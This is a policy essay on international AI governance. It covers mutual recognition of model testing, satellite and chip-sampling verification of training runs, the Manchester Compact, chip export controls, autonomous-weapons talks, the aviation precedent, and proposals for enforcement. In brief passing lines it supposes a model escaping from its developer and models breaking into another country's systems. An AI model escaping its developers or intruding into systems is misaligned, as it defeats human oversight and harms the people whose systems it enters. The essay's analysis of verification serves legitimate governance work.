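States can agree on principles quickly because principles commit them to so little. In 2023, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of AI. PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* criticised it for neglecting present harms. A narrow principle can be more useful. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, so officers on each side at least know what their own government has ruled out.

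Mutual recognition of test results mainly saves work. Testing 20 new models a year would take about 960 person-weeks by the earlier estimate, so 20 countries would need about 19,200 in total if each tested every model, but only 960 if they shared the results. Laboratories would then take their models to the most lenient tester, however, just as companies might choose the most lenient private regulator. Countries would have to repeat some of each other's tests to prevent this.

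A state can impose export controls without an agreement, but they are less effective if other suppliers sell the restricted goods. Binding limits would do the most to restrain a race, but they are also the hardest to verify.

### What a satellite can and cannot show

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs of Huawei's Horinger site and worked out how much power the buildings could use. They excluded one zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Coloured blurs in the images showed that fans were turning in other buildings. They estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the site had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 36,000 and 141,000.

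That range is too wide to enforce a precise limit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's maximum at about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A training run using 40% of this would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in 18 days. Across the range, it would take between 10 and 41 days. A satellite can therefore show that Huawei could train a model of that size at Horinger, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

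To detect a forbidden training run, inspectors need access to the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check a sample against what the owner had declared. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a site's 80,000 chips, a random sample of 35 chips would include at least one of them 99% of the time. The method depends on secure chips, which manufacturers would have to develop and both sides would have to trust.

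Sampling would not reveal a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. A secret site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. At Horinger's efficiency it would need only 21 megawatts, so it might look like an ordinary industrial building. States would have to track chips from the factory onwards to find such sites. They are far from able to do this, since Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use computing power unless cloud companies check their customers.

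### The Manchester Compact

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham's office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

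As announced, the guardrails contain no deadlines, required evidence or penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could supply some of what is missing. But the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A standard requiring developers to prove they could control such systems would therefore amount to a ban on them for now, which some G20 members would surely reject. A standard for reporting incidents or admitting inspectors would be easier to meet and to check.

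The G20 has heard similar proposals before. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* quotes the Indian prime minister asking for human oversight, safety by design and transparency. The group's own *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated September 2, opens with productivity and economic growth. Britain has until the Manchester summit on November 27 and 28, 2027, to persuade the same governments to accept duties as well. Burnham's offer to let other countries use the institute's expertise may be more useful than the text, because it could start mutual recognition.

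### Chips, models and rivalry

Two export measures from the autumn of 2026 have more legal force than the compact, but they do less to require safe behaviour.

Chinese laboratories had been remotely using Nvidia chips located in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that American rules did not limit this access and that its extent was unknown. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that since November 19, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

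American supporters of chip controls mostly defend them as a way to stay ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the real contest as one over advanced AI rather than chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would help its laboratories catch up. The controls could still reduce harm by delaying powerful open-weight models, which would give hospitals and software makers longer to prepare. But they don't require any laboratory, Chinese or American, to test a model. They also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips in China, where foreign inspectors would find it harder to monitor them.

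China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft would do little to prevent it, since a criminal could still use a Chinese model online or download one that is already public. It would do more to keep valuable methods away from foreign competitors. (The American government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models had a stated concern with security, but it too set no public safety standard.)

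### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how slowly states can move toward agreement on a dangerous use of AI. Members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed these weapons for 13 years. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating, and a year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

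On November 21, 2026, the convention's 128 members gave the experts two more years to write rules, but postponed deciding whether they will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. A campaign group had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to one. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Any rules will arrive at least 15 years after the talks began.

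The convention's consensus rule is a larger obstacle than the time needed for talks. If each of 128 members independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a text, there would be a 72% chance that at least one objected, compared with 5% if there were five members. A shortage of negotiating days did not cause the delay. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes one plan for 25 days of talks in 2027 and another for 15 days in each of the next two years, either of which would fit into six working weeks.

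An agreement on frontier laboratories might be easier to reach than one on autonomous weapons, because armies want those weapons, whereas no government wants a model to escape from its developer. But states would have to reach it much faster for it to be useful, since laboratories replace their best models every few months.

### What aviation did differently

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in late 1944, after about five weeks of talks. The convention left detailed technical standards to a new organisation, whose council adopts them by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless a majority of member states object. States also accept each other's aircraft safety certificates if the certificates meet the shared minimum.

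Countries with large markets do much of the work of enforcing international agreements. In January 2014, the US aviation authority decided that India's regulator fell short of international standards and stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

An AI agreement could copy aviation's two-thirds vote, automatic updates and loss of market access. A small group of states could start it and let others join. The comparison with aviation works best for models that laboratories run on their own machines and sell abroad, because a government can keep those off its market. It works less well for open-weight models, which can spread without anyone's permission, whereas an aircraft has to land somewhere. Aviation agreements also had the advantage that all governments wanted safe flights and could not easily hide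 a crash.

### Cheating, power and enforcement

Sceptics warn that states might cheat on an AI agreement, and there is precedent for this. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and then ran a very large secret programme to make them. A government that believed AI would decide the next war would have at least as strong a reason to cheat.

Punishing a powerful state that breaks an agreement is also difficult. The United States has already denied China its best chips, so it can't deter China with that threat. It could offer to sell China some of them in return for inspections. Countries with few chips object that they would suffer from an accident but have little say over the rules, and that a limit on new training runs could make the lead of American companies permanent.

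The best reply to doubts about cheating and enforcement is that a few states control most of the hardware. Tao cites estimates that the United States and China together have about 85% of AI computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A handful of governments could therefore cut off new chips to most cheats without asking 128 countries. China is the hardest case because it has its own chip industry, but memory chips are a bottleneck there too. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

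This advantage won't last indefinitely. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then in three years the secret site that now needs five months for a large run could get the same result in under six days. Control over hardware also doesn't help countries that have none, unless the states that have it give them a vote.

### What to ask of leading states and the rest

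The United States and China should start by agreeing to warn each other within 24 hours of learning that a model from one country has broken into systems in the other, a duty that needs no inspections. They should publish the number of warnings every year. If investigators trace an unreported break-in to one side, the other should publish the evidence and suspend new technology licences for six months.

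By the end of 2028, Washington and Beijing should both declare every data centre with more computing power than 50,000 H100s, and let a joint team examine 40 randomly chosen chips at each site twice a year. Washington could use its November rule to encourage this by granting licences to data centres that serve Chinese companies if they accept the same inspections, and revoking the licence of any that refuses. Beijing should offer its simplified open-source licence only to developers that have tested a model for dangerous abilities and published the results. If outside testers cannot reproduce the results, the developer should lose the licence for its next model.

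Before the Manchester summit, Britain should rewrite the four guardrails as duties with deadlines. It should open the compact to any state willing to sign, even if some G20 members refuse. Signatories should report every six months on the incidents reported to them and the inspections they carried out. A state that misses two reports should lose its vote on new standards until it files them.

Countries without large laboratories can still use their markets to influence AI developers. They should agree to accept each other's tests and refuse public contracts for any frontier model that no recognised institute has tested. A second country should repeat one test in ten. If an institute repeatedly misses dangers that others find, other countries should stop accepting its results.

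States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons should set a deadline of December 2028. If the experts have not produced a binding text by then, these states should negotiate one outside the convention, as others did to ban landmines. The landmine treaty was signed 14 months after the first call for it in 1996. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, so members of a new treaty should also refuse to buy autonomous weapons from any state that stays out.
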